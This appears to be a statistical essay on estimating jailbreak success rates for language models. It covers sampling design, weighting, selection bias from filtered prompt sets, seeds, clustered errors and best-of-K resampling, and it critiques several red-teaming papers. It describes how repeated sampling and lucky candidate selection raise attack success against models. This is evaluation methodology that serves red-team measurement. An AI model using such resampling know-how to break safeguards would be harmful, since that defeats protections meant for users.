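Number the prompts from 1 to N, and let Yᵢ be 1 if prompt i produces a harmful answer and 0 if it does not. The unknown quantity is the whole list θ = (Y₁, …, Y_N). The sampling design picks a set of prompts s with probability p(s), and the log records which prompts the tester ran and what happened. The probability of the log is therefore

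P(log | θ) = p(s) if θ agrees with every recorded outcome, and 0 otherwise.

Since p(s) does not depend on θ, every pool that agrees with the log has exactly the same likelihood.

For example, a tester draws one prompt at random from a pool of three. It is prompt 2, and the model refuses. If each prompt either succeeds or is refused, there are eight possible pools, and four of them have a refusal at prompt 2. Those four have jailbreak rates of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The observed result has a probability of 1/3 under each of them, so it is not evidence for any one of the four over the others.

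If 100 prompts from a pool of 1,000 are tested and three give harmful answers, 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pools are consistent with the log, with harmful rates from 0.3% to 90.3%. The likelihood function is flat over all of them, so it doesn't narrow that range. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) credits this result to V. P. Godambe, who published it in 1966. Three years later, Debabrata Basu extended it to designs in which earlier outcomes help decide which unit comes next, in a paper that DasGupta (2011) reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*. Basu concluded that "the analyst need not even know the sampling design that produced the data".

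Godambe drew the opposite conclusion, that the likelihood principle does not suit surveys. *The Scaled Uniform Model Revisited* (2018) presents the example as a problem for the conditionality principle too. The set of drawn prompts is an ancillary statistic, so a tester who conditions on it must treat the prompts as if someone had chosen them deliberately. That is hard to accept when the sample's rate is usually within a few points of the pool's. But the paper also points out that the example has many more unknowns than observations, and nothing in the setup relates the untested prompts to the tested ones.

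Godambe also complained that the likelihood principle treats two very similar problems differently. Recording only the colours of balls drawn from a bag gives an informative likelihood function, but also recording numbers on the balls makes the function flat. Basu answered with the example of a class of 100 students, some of whom have seen the musical *Hair*. If the students' names are unrelated to whether they saw it, the surveyor should leave the names out of the data.

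A jailbreak tester can do the same and keep only the count of three in 100. The likelihood function then depends on the number of harmful prompts in the pool, and the data favour 30 over 100 by a factor of about 54. (The factor was 39 under the binomial model, which ignores that the tester has run a tenth of the pool.) But the count has this distribution only because the tester drew the prompts at random, so the sampling design matters again. An analyst who keeps the prompts' identities can reach the same factor of 54 by assuming that, for any given number of harmful prompts, every arrangement of them across the pool is equally probable.

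### Weighting by the selection probability

If some prompts were more likely than others to enter the test, a design-based analyst corrects for this with weights. Let πᵢ be the probability that prompt i enters the test. The estimated number of harmful prompts in the pool is

Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the tested prompts.

Prompt i contributes Yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is πᵢ × Yᵢ/πᵢ = Yᵢ. These averages add up to the pool's true total, so the estimate is unbiased. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) explains the weight 1/πᵢ as the number of units that each sampled unit represents. For example, a prompt with a selection probability of 1/9 represents nine prompts, including itself.

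The derivation makes no assumption about how the outcomes were produced, but it requires every πᵢ to be above zero, because weighting cannot correct for the absence of a prompt that had no chance of entering the test.

*Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General"* (2011), by a government survey statistician, cites a 1983 paper by Hansen, Madow and Tepping as the main case for design-based inference. They argued that it is preferable for describing a population from a reasonably large, well-designed survey because it avoids the errors of a wrong model and loses little precision.

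### Basu's elephants

Basu's best-known attack on the estimator is a story from 1971. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that one of them, Sambo, was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. So the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

The circus statistician objects that this plan cannot give an unbiased estimate because it involves no random selection. They compromise on a plan that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900. They draw Sambo, who weighs y. The owner expects the estimate to be 50y, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is y divided by 99/100, or 100y/99. If they had drawn Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

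Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes if the plan selects Sambo and 19,600 tonnes if it selects any other elephant. The average is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200 tonnes, the herd's true weight. But *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out in a commentary on the story that every possible sample gives an estimate far from the truth.

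To expose the problem, Basu suggested subtracting the part already observed from the estimated total, which leaves an implied guess about the rest. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, an estimated total of 4.04 tonnes implies that the other 49 elephants weigh 40 kilograms between them. In the running example, an estimate of 30 harmful prompts in the pool implies that there are 27 among the 900 untested, in addition to the three observed, which is at least reasonable.

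In *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, Berger (2024) explains that the story shows that being unbiased over the random selection is not enough to justify an estimate. Basu was not criticising the estimator's practical use, and the story does not show that selection probabilities are always irrelevant. The owner could ignore them only because the old records and the trainer provided a good model of the herd.

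In the published discussion of Basu's essay, J. C. Koop suggested making each elephant's selection probability proportional to its old weight. If all the elephants had grown by the same factor, the estimate would then be exactly right whichever one the plan selected. Basu replied that a surveyor can set only one list of selection probabilities but usually has many totals to estimate. Testers have the same difficulty when they use one sample of prompts to estimate jailbreak rates for fraud, weapons and self-harm, because probabilities that suit one category may suit the others badly.

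Jaroslav Hájek kept the probabilities but changed the formula, dividing the weighted total of the new weights by the weighted total of the old ones and multiplying by the herd's old total. With Sambo on the scales this gives 50y. Basu saw no particular merit in it, because a surveyor who knows that the ratios of new to old weights are nearly equal can use the plain ratio. Indeed, with only one elephant the selection probability cancels out of Hájek's formula. With larger samples it does not. The simplest version, for when there are no old weights, is

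(Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ),

which is a weighted average, so it can never give a jailbreak rate above 100%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can. If a prompt with a selection probability of 1 in 2,000 produces a harmful answer, it adds 2,000 to the estimated number of harmful prompts in a pool of 1,000.

### A pool with two kinds of prompts

Red-teamers often select prompts unequally because they want to focus on those likely to cause jailbreaks. Suppose a pool has 900 ordinary prompts, of which 1% produce a harmful answer, and 100 hard ones, of which 40% do. Then 9 + 40 = 49 of the 1,000 prompts produce a harmful answer, a rate of 4.9%. A tester runs 100 trials on each group and gets the typical result of 1 harmful answer from the ordinary prompts and 40 from the hard ones.

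| | Ordinary | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prompts tested | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Selection probability | 1/9 | 1 | |
| Harmful answers | 1 | 40 | 41 |

The raw attack success rate is 41/200, or 20.5% of the tested prompts, more than four times the pool's rate.

Weighting corrects this, and so does modelling by group. With weighting, the one success among the ordinary prompts counts nine times and each success among the hard prompts counts once, so the estimate is 9 + 40 = 49 prompts, or 4.9%. An analyst who instead assumes a separate rate for each group estimates 1% for ordinary prompts and 40% for hard ones, then combines them in the pool's proportions to get 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. The two methods agree because, when the tester draws at random within each group, the weight is the group's size divided by the number tested, so both calculations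 are the same sum in a different order. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior on the ordinary rate is slightly higher, at 5.7%, because after a single success in 100, the rate among the 800 untested prompts could still be higher than 1%.

The equal split was a sensible design, even though the raw figure is very misleading. Its weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of 200.

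Weighting still works if the log includes each prompt's selection probability, even if it omits the prompt's group. Without those probabilities, an analyst can still use modelling if the log includes the groups and their sizes in the pool, provided that the tested prompts are typical of their groups. An analyst who has neither cannot correct for how the prompts were sampled. A standard 95% interval based on 41 harmful answers in 200 would run from about 15% to 27%, and the analyst could not tell from the log that the true figure is 4.9%.

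*Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) uses Bayes' theorem to show that if selection is related to the outcome, the model that holds for the population does not hold for the sample. In this pool, harmful prompts have an average selection probability of 41/49, against 0.2 for all prompts, so the rate among tested prompts is 4.9% × (41/49)/0.2 = 20.5%. The paper adds that analysts generally cannot use the sample to check a population model unless the design is uninformative.

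### Too many kinds of prompts to model

Two groups are easy to model. In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example with far too many groups to model easily. Robins and Wasserman (2012) use it in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* to argue that Bayesian methods can fail when they ignore known selection probabilities.

Their example can be restated as a jailbreak test. A tester has a model's answers to 1,000 requests. Each request has a description x, a list of 100,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Paying an expert to judge an answer is expensive, so the tester tosses a biased coin for each one and pays only if it lands heads. The tester chose the function π(x) that gives the probability of heads, which is never below some small number δ. The unknown function θ(x) is the probability that the answer to a request with description x is harmful. The tester wants to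 know the average of θ(x) over all descriptions.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate adds up 1/π(x) for every answer that the expert judged harmful, then divides by 1,000. Robins and Wasserman give a 95% interval that is valid whatever θ is. It extends on either side of the estimate by

√(log(40) / (2nδ²)).

The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it can start out very wide. If δ is 0.1, it is 43 percentage points with 1,000 requests and 4.3 points with 100,000.

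The known coin probabilities cancel in the likelihood function, leaving a factor θ(x) for each answer judged harmful and 1 − θ(x) for each one judged harmless. With 100,000 numbers in each description, hardly any two requests are alike, so the data give information about θ at fewer than 1,000 points and none anywhere else. A Bayesian with a very flexible prior that does not depend on π therefore gets a posterior for the average that is almost the same as the prior.

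Assuming that similar requests have similar rates would help if the descriptions were short. Robins and Wasserman reply that with so many dimensions, the assumption has to be extremely strong before the data can be used to estimate the rates of untested requests, and an assumption that strong can badly bias the answer. They cite a theorem from the 1997 paper that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees an estimate close to the truth for every possible θ and π. The theorem concerns worst cases, in which θ and π are related in a complicated way. They note that when the coin is fair for every request, a 1969 result by Ericson gives a Bayesian estimate that converges as fast as Horvitz–Thompson.

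A Bayesian could make the coin probabilities π informative about θ by choosing a prior in which θ depends on π. Robins and Wasserman consider this artificial. They argue that once a Bayesian has asked the person who set the probabilities for all their opinions about θ, the probabilities themselves add nothing more.

Robins and Wasserman's title refers to the economist Christopher Sims, a Nobel prize winner who defended the Bayesian side. By their account, Sims suggested replacing each record with a single number, 1/π(x) if the expert judged the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and then modelling those numbers. The resulting posterior closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Robins and Wasserman think it odd for a Bayesian to throw away data. They call any such move "frequentist pursuit" and see nothing wrong with it, but they question whether it is worth the trouble.

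Datta and Polson describe a later proposal by Sims that is harder to dismiss. It divides the requests into bands with similar values of π, assumes that θ and π are unrelated within each band, and estimates one rate per band. This is the group analysis from the two-group pool, with bands of selection probability as the groups. There is good reason to use it in a jailbreak test, because a tester usually sets π high for requests that look dangerous, so the probabilities summarise an informed opinion about θ. A Bayesian could ignore them only after learning the tester's full opinion of every request, which would take too long to collect.

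Simpson (2022), in *On that example of Robins and Ritov*, argues that Bayesians can use the sampling mechanism without changing the prior. Simpson uses a version with a large number of groups and a separate prior for each group's mean. The posterior describes the groups, but linking it to a population average requires information from outside the model, in this case the known coin probabilities. Simpson uses the posterior to predict what new samples would look like under the same coin tosses, then substitutes the observed counts. The result is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate apart from a correction that pulls each observation towards the prior mean. Simpson treats this correction as small, which is true only if the prior is wide. With one observation per group and a prior as spread out as the observations, the formula gives half the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

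Datta and Polson compared several estimators in simulations with 1,000 groups and a sample of 100. Li's Bayesian estimator, which assumes that the groups' rates vary around a common mean, is roughly the raw share of successes among the observed outcomes. When the rates were unrelated to the selection probabilities and lay between 10% and 40%, the root mean squared error was 10.8 percentage points for Horvitz–Thompson, 8.6 for Hájek's version, 8.0 for a method by Ghosh that groups similar selection probabilities, and 6.0 for Li's estimator.

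The ranking changed when groups with higher rates were also more likely to be sampled. Li's estimator was then too high, and the grouped method had the smallest error. Datta and Polson show that in large samples Li's estimator is off by the covariance between the rates and the selection probabilities, divided by the average selection probability. For the two-group pool, that is 0.0312/0.2, or 15.6 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 4.9% to 20.5%. They also cite Linero's argument that seemingly harmless priors like Li's assume in advance that there is very little selection bias. Red-teamers look for prompts that work, so that assumption is usually false for them.

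### When a design is ignorable

In 1976 Donald Rubin set out conditions under which likelihood-based and Bayesian analysts can ignore how their data were selected. A test on a pool of prompts must meet two conditions for analysts to do this.

1. Given everything in the log, the probability of the selection that occurred does not depend on the outcomes of the untested prompts.
2. The unknowns that govern the selection are separate from the unknowns that govern the outcomes. For a Bayesian, this means that the prior treats them as independent.

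A design that meets both conditions is ignorable. The selection factor is then constant in the likelihood, as in the derivation of the flat likelihood.

The equal split meets both conditions if the log records the group of every prompt in the pool, because the tester's choice depended on nothing else. If the groups are missing, the first condition fails, because hard prompts were more likely to enter the test and also more likely to produce harmful answers. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023), which defends the Bayesian approach, notes that supporters of design-based inference have often criticised modellers for treating units as independent and identically distributed. That criticism is right for the two-group pool. The design is ignorable only if the analyst's model includes whatever the tester used to choose the prompts.

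Meeting Rubin's conditions also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The coin tosses in the Robins–Ritov example meet both conditions because π depends only on the recorded description, yet the likelihood gives almost no information about the average. Ignorability allows the analyst to drop the selection probabilities from the likelihood, but the analyst still needs a model good enough to estimate the average without them.

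### How red teams choose prompts

The common ways of choosing red-team prompts differ in what the log must contain before anyone can draw a conclusion about the pool.

| How the tester chose | Selection probabilities | What a model-based analysis needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | Known and equal | Only the outcomes and the size of the pool |
| Random draw within groups | Known, but different for each group | The group of each tested prompt and the size of each group |
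| Kept prompts that broke an earlier model | 1 for kept prompts, 0 for the rest | The earlier results, and some tests of the discarded prompts |
| Chose the next prompt after seeing the last answer | Usually unknown | A record of everything that influenced the choice |

A simple random sample gives every prompt equal weight, so its jailbreak rate needs no correction. When prompts are sampled within groups, readers need the group sizes to weight the results correctly, and the main risk is that the published file of prompts and labels leaves those sizes out.

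Filtering requests by past results does more damage. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 candidate requests, finds that 50 of them get harmful answers from an older model, and keeps only those as a test set. A new model gives harmful answers to 20 of the 50, so its attack success rate is 40% on the kept requests. Its rate on all 1,000 could be anything from 2% to 97%. If the developer saved the old results, the filter meets Rubin's conditions, because the choice depended only on recorded data. But the new model was never tested on the 950 discarded requests, so any estimate for them depends entirely on the statistical model's assumptions. Weighting can't fill the gap either, because those requests had no chance of being selected. Testing the new model on a random 100 of them would solve the problem. If one of the 100 succeeded, the estimated rate for the full set would be (20 + 9.5)/1,000,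 or about 3%.

A filtered set can also make the new model look worse than a third model that played no part in the filtering, just because the new model resembles the old one and shares its weaknesses. But it gives the new model an unearned advantage over the old model, which failed on every kept request by construction. If outcomes vary between runs instead of being fixed, and the old model gives a harmful answer to any request 5% of the time, one pass through 1,000 requests would yield about 50 harmful answers. A second pass through those 50 requests would yield only two or three. A developer who ran the old model once to build the set and then tested an identical copy would see the rate fall from 100% to about 5%.

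Human red-teamers often choose the next prompt after reading the last answer. If the choice depends only on what the log contains, the design is still ignorable, and the probability of each choice cancels from the likelihood just as a stopping rule does. Suppose a red-teamer draws from the two-group pool, using a shuffled list for each group. The first 20 ordinary prompts give no successes and the first 20 hard prompts give eight, so the red-teamer spends the next 60 trials on hard prompts and gets 24 more. The raw success rate over all 100 trials is 32%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the pool gives 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40% = 4%, close to the true 4.9%.

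Frequentists have to be more careful here, because following up successes can bias a group's observed rate. If a red-teamer tries one prompt from a group and tries a second only if the first succeeds, a group with a true rate of 40% will have an average observed rate of 28%. The design-based correction requires the probability of each choice. Software that chooses at random can log those probabilities, but a person usually can't supply them.

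Unlogged hunches are a more serious problem, and Basu and Hájek disagreed about a version of this problem. Hájek thought that selection probabilities always depend in some vague way on the unknown values, because the same background facts influence both. Basu answered that this does no harm if the surveyor already knows those facts, since the selection then reveals nothing new. But he made an exception for an owner who asks the trainer to name the first three elephants that come to mind. The trainer might think of those three because they have stopped eating, and the owner, who does not know this, cannot analyse their weights. Basu would have the trainer choose at random instead, because he found a known method, even a flawed one, easier to trust than an unknown one that might be better.

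An experienced red-teamer is in the same position as the trainer. Suppose the red-teamer picks 100 of the 900 ordinary prompts by feel and finds five of the nine that work. The ordinary group then appears to have a rate of 5% instead of 1%, and the group analysis gives 8.5% for the pool instead of 4.9%. Recording the groups does not correct this, because the red-teamer used a hunch to choose among prompts within the same group. Rubin's first condition fails because the choice of prompts was related to the outcomes of the untested ones in a way that the log does not capture.

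The red-teamer can fix this by scoring how promising each prompt in the pool looks before running any of them. The score is then a recorded feature, like the group, so the analyst can model the jailbreak rate at each score, as long as the red-teamer also runs some low-scoring prompts. This is not possible when red-teamers write new prompts as they go, because there is no list to score. Their successes prove that the model can be broken, but their success rate does not estimate the rate for any wider set of requests.

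## Random seeds and repeated attempts

The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, although the previous section assumed that a prompt gets the same label every time. A tester who runs each prompt several times therefore samples both the prompts and the answers to each prompt. The seeds in the log identify the answers.

### Two roles of a seed

A seed that controls the model's own sampling has the same role in a test as in ordinary use, where users never see the seed. If 20% of seeds lead to a harmful answer to a prompt, about 20% of the people who send that prompt will get one. So variation across these seeds is part of the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

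Other seeds control things that don't affect what a user would receive, such as the order of the prompts, the bootstrap resampling or the judge's sampling. The conclusion shouldn't depend on these seeds, so the tester should average the results over several values of each.

The seed of a randomised attack can be averaged over or held fixed, depending on the claim. An attacker who runs the attack once gets one seed by chance, so the one-shot rate should average over attack seeds. But if someone used a seed to search for one fixed text that everyone then reuses, other search seeds are needed only for claims about the search method, not for claims about the text.

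### When the prompt and the seed settle the answer

If the model's weights are fixed and the computer always carries out the same calculation in the same way, the prompt and the seed completely determine the answer. If prompt 17 with seed 42 gave a harmful answer, it will do so every time. A tester who has run five seeds still doesn't know what the others would do, even though conditioning on both the prompt and the seed seems to leave nothing random, and so no uncertainty to report.

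The outcomes for the seeds that nobody ran remain unknown. If the software accepts 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, the prompt's success rate θᵢ is the share of them that produce a harmful answer. The log records five of those outcomes. Without a further assumption, the likelihood function is flat over the rest, as it is for the untested prompts in a pool.

The two solutions that work for prompts also work for seeds. The tester can draw the seeds at random. The number of harmful answers in five draws then very nearly follows a binomial distribution with rate θᵢ, however the model turns seeds into text. Alternatively, the tester can assume that the seeds are exchangeable, meaning that any rearrangement of the outcomes among them is equally probable. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no outcomes behaves like independent draws with an unknown rate. Under that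 assumption, seeds 0 to 4 are as good as five random ones.

Exchangeability is a much safer assumption for seeds than for prompts. A tester can usually see that one prompt is more alarming than another, but nobody has a reason to expect more harm from seed 7 than from seed 8, and designers of pseudorandom generators try to rule out such patterns. The assumption fails if someone picked the seeds after seeing their results or if the software silently reuses one seed.

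A recent experiment shows why the log should record the seed of every attempt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) list a seed of 0 among the settings for Llama 2-7B. They sent the model 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each. If every call had restarted from seed 0 on a deterministic machine, the 100 answers to a request would have been identical. But a single answer per request had produced no jailbreaks, while with 100 answers per request, a judge model that scored their content found at least one jailbreak for half of the requests. Something other than the listed seed must have changed between calls. The software may have continued one random sequence from call to call, or ignored the seed setting.

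Computers do not always repeat a calculation exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues used a setting that should always select the most probable token and still got slightly different answers to the same prompt. They suspected that low-precision arithmetic and splitting the model across several processors caused the differences. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

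Because of this variation, the same prompt and seed can produce different answers, but it does not replace the two solutions. The tester neither controls the variation nor knows its distribution, and it may depend on what else the server is doing. Treating these answers as independent draws still requires an assumption about exchangeability. Many of the differences are also small changes in wording that would not change the judge's label.

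### The variance of a rate from N prompts and S seeds

Suppose a tester draws N prompts independently from a large population and runs each with S seeds. Prompt i has probability θᵢ of success on each attempt. For a given prompt, the share of successful attempts has mean θᵢ and variance θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/S. The prompts themselves also vary, and the total variance of one prompt's share is the variance of its mean plus the mean of its variance, or Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/S. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts, averages N of these independent shares, so its variance is

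Var(θ)/N + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(NS).

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and the second from chance variation between attempts at the same prompt. Running more seeds reduces only the second term. When S is 1, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/N, the usual formula for one attempt per prompt, where p is the one-shot rate.

For example, two models both have a one-shot rate of 20%. The even model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer on each prompt. The split model always gives a harmful answer on 20% of prompts and never does on the rest. A tester runs 100 prompts with five seeds each.

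| | Even model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mean variance within prompts | 0.16 | 0 |
| Standard error of the one-shot rate | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Best-of-5 rate | 67% | 20% |
| Rate at which all five attempts succeed | 0.03% | 20% |

For the even model, the 500 answers are as informative as answers to 500 separate prompts, and the standard error is √(0.16/500) = 0.018. For the split model, the second to fifth answers to each prompt have the same result as the first, so the test has only 100 independent results and the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.040. The best-of-5 rate is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% for the even model and 20% for the split model.

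If the conclusion is only about the 100 prompts tested, the first term disappears, so the even model's standard error stays at 0.018 and the split model's falls to zero. If the conclusion is about a pool of 1,000 prompts, the tester has run a tenth of the pool, so the first term shrinks by a tenth and the split model's standard error is about 0.038.

The tester can estimate both kinds of standard error from the log. For a conclusion about the prompt population, the tester calculates each prompt's success share and divides the standard deviation of the N shares by √N. This already includes the variation within prompts, so adding that variation separately would count it twice. For a conclusion about the same prompts only, the tester sums rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(S − 1) over all prompts, where rᵢ is the success share of prompt i, then takes the square root of the sum and divides it by N.

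With a budget of 500 attempts and plenty of prompts, running 500 prompts once each would give a standard error of 0.018 for either model. New prompts are therefore at least as good as repeats for estimating the one-shot rate in a population. Repeats are useful when the supply of prompts is limited, when the target is a fixed list, or when the tester wants a best-of-K rate.

The formula assumes that random variation in the results is independent across prompts, but a shared attack seed can make this false. Suppose an attack draws one text per run and adds it to every request. Half of the possible texts succeed on 40% of prompts, and the other half never succeed. The one-shot rate is 20%, but any single run will have a success rate of either about 40% or zero. With five runs, the standard error is at least 0.2/√5 = 0.089, however many prompts each run contains. The tester has to compare whole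 runs to detect this error, because all the prompts share the same five texts and the spread between prompts doesn't reveal it.

### Clustered standard errors

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this kind of analysis into language model evaluation. It treats benchmark questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" and divides the variance into the same two parts. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the mean variance within them is 1/6. A second answer per question then cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

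Miller also warns that the usual formula goes wrong if an analyst pools all the answers as though they were independent. For the split model, it would give 0.018 instead of 0.040. Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, correct this by adding the products of the deviations of every pair of results in the same group. If sⱼ is one result, s̄ is the overall mean and n is the number of results, the squared standard error is the usual one plus

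(1/n²) × Σ (sⱼ − s̄)(sₖ − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs of different results in the same group.

When answers tend to agree, this sum is positive and the interval is wider. If each prompt is its own group and has the same number of seeds, the result is almost exactly the standard error calculated from the N shares.

Related questions can also form a group. Miller tested reading-comprehension benchmarks with several questions about each passage. On one of them, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, while the usual formula gave 0.44. A red-team set with ten rewordings of each request is grouped in the same way.

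*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that applies these methods to tables of individual results, including repeated answers to the same item. Its description attributes the threefold increase in standard error to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller found it for questions that share a passage. With S seeds, repeats alone can increase the standard error by a factor of at most √S, which is 2.2 for five seeds, so an increase of more than three times would need at least ten.

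When two models answer the same prompts, the tester can analyse the difference on each prompt, which cancels the difficulty common to both models. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, in which each model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that the smallest difference a test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points when each model answers each question ten times instead of once. (Miller used a slightly larger variance than the stated correlation implies, and the corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points.) Giving both models the same seed does not have a similar effect, because different models turn the same random numbers into unrelated answers.

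Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation within prompts, because this changes the model's behaviour and can shift that variation to differences between prompts. If whether the model refuses depends only on the first token, and each prompt has an 80% chance of a refusal, the model will refuse every prompt at temperature zero and the measured rate will be 0%.

Longjohn and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they tested GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 98 prompts and did not refuse the other two. After 50 sampled answers to each prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. So for about six prompts, each sampled answer had at least a 5% chance of not being a refusal. They treat the 100 prompts as fixed, so their intervals cover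 only random variation in the answers to those prompts and do not apply to a wider population of prompts.

### How resampling raises a reported rate

The one-shot rate is the average of θ over the population, and the best-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ. A tester with n attempts on a prompt can estimate its best-of-K rate, for any K up to n, as the share of all possible sets of K attempts that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten attempts, 196 of the 252 possible sets of five contain at least one, so the estimated best-of-5 rate is 78%. This method requires the results of all n attempts, including those after the first success.

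Chouldechova and colleagues used repeated sampling to re-examine the first section's comparison between an attack with 392 attempts per prompt and another with a single attempt. The 392-attempt attack varied the model's sampling settings, and its developers had concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 answers to each of the same 100 prompts under every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

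These results are compatible because, at higher temperatures, the success rate fell for many prompts but rose from almost zero to a small positive rate for others. Suppose one prompt falls from 100% to 90% and five others rise from 0% to 2%. The one-shot rate does not change. But each of the five now has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts, and the prompt at 90% is still almost certain to succeed, so on average about three more prompts count as broken.

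In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 attack methods, and the best reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap has no clear meaning. But most of the other methods scored below 60%, so anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new attack should also report the rate from repeating the unaltered request K times.

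Nguyen and colleagues found that such figures can depend heavily on the judge. With 100 answers per request, their experiment gave a success rate of 100% when they checked only for common refusal phrases, but 50% when they used the judge model. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Scoring each request by its most harmful answer also makes a judge's mistakes more likely to affect the result. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one answer in a set of 100 harmless ones about 63% of the time.

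The 50% figure, if right, is compatible with finding no jailbreaks in the single-answer test. If every request had a one-shot jailbreak rate of 0.7%, the best-of-100 rate would be about 50%, but a test with one answer to each of the 50 requests would produce no jailbreaks 70% of the time.

Changing how many answers an attack can use per request can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that used one answer per request with another that could use up to 25, and the second led by 32 points on one model. When both could use at most five, the first led by 50 points. However, the new limit also cut the second attack from five parallel searches to one, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of answers alone.

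### Requiring every verdict to be harmful

Monteuuis and colleagues instead count a jailbreak as successful only if k verdicts in a row are harmful. If h is the probability of a harmful verdict on an answer, the answer counts as a success with probability hᵏ, so a larger k can only lower the rate. They tested four attacks on five openly available models with two judge models. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations they examined.

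The paper's introduction and results section disagree about the effect of the judge's temperature. The introduction states that raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section reports a fall of up to 54 points, from 86% to 32% for one attack, when success requires ten harmful verdicts. The fall makes more sense. At temperature 0 the judge gives the same verdict every time, so requiring ten harmful verdicts is no stricter than requiring one. With a randomised judge, even an answer that gets a harmful verdict 91% of the time has only a 39% chance of getting ten in a row. If every answer behind the 86% had about a 91% chance of a harmful verdict, a single verdict per answer would still have given a success rate of about 78%, so most of the drop would come from requiring ten. A higher temperature can move the single-verdict rate either way,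 because some borderline answers gain harmful labels and others lose them.

The same results suggest that the judge gave all ten verdicts on the same stored answer. With the judge at temperature zero, the success rate was the same with one verdict as with ten. If the model had written a new answer before each verdict, some of those answers would probably have been refusals, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The 12-to-24-point drop therefore seems to measure inconsistency in the judge, and is little evidence of whether a user who repeated the prompt would get another harmful answer.

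The evidence on attack seeds is weak. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers need not report the attack seed when they only want to rank attacks, but their comparison uses five seeds and only ten prompts, and ten prompts are too few to establish that. One changed verdict moves a run's rate by ten points. The gap between the seeds with the highest and lowest rates was at most 20 points for most combinations, and the largest gap was 50. If each of ten prompts succeeds half the time, chance alone gives an average gap of 36 points between the highest and lowest of five runs.

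An appendix nevertheless calculates intervals from 5,000 results, described as 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. This is hard to reconcile with the ten prompts, or with the statement that all the experiments use a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful prompts. The calculation also treats the five results for each prompt as independent. At a success rate of 50%, 5,000 independent results give a margin of 1.4 percentage points either side. If all five results for each prompt were the same, the margin for a wider population of prompts would be 3.1 points with 1,000 prompts, 10 with 100 and about 31 with ten.

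Some attacks try many candidate texts and keep the first one that produces a response the judge labels harmful, so they can select a text by luck. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts during the search instead of one, the success rate in later evaluation rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. To measure how well the chosen text works, a tester should therefore run it again with new seeds and exclude the result that led to its selection.

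### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Attackers can make far more attempts than most testers can run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of success rates across prompts to predict best-of-K rates for large K from fewer attempts.

The obvious method of putting each prompt's observed success share into 1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ fails for prompts with no observed successes, because it gives them a zero chance of success for any K. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

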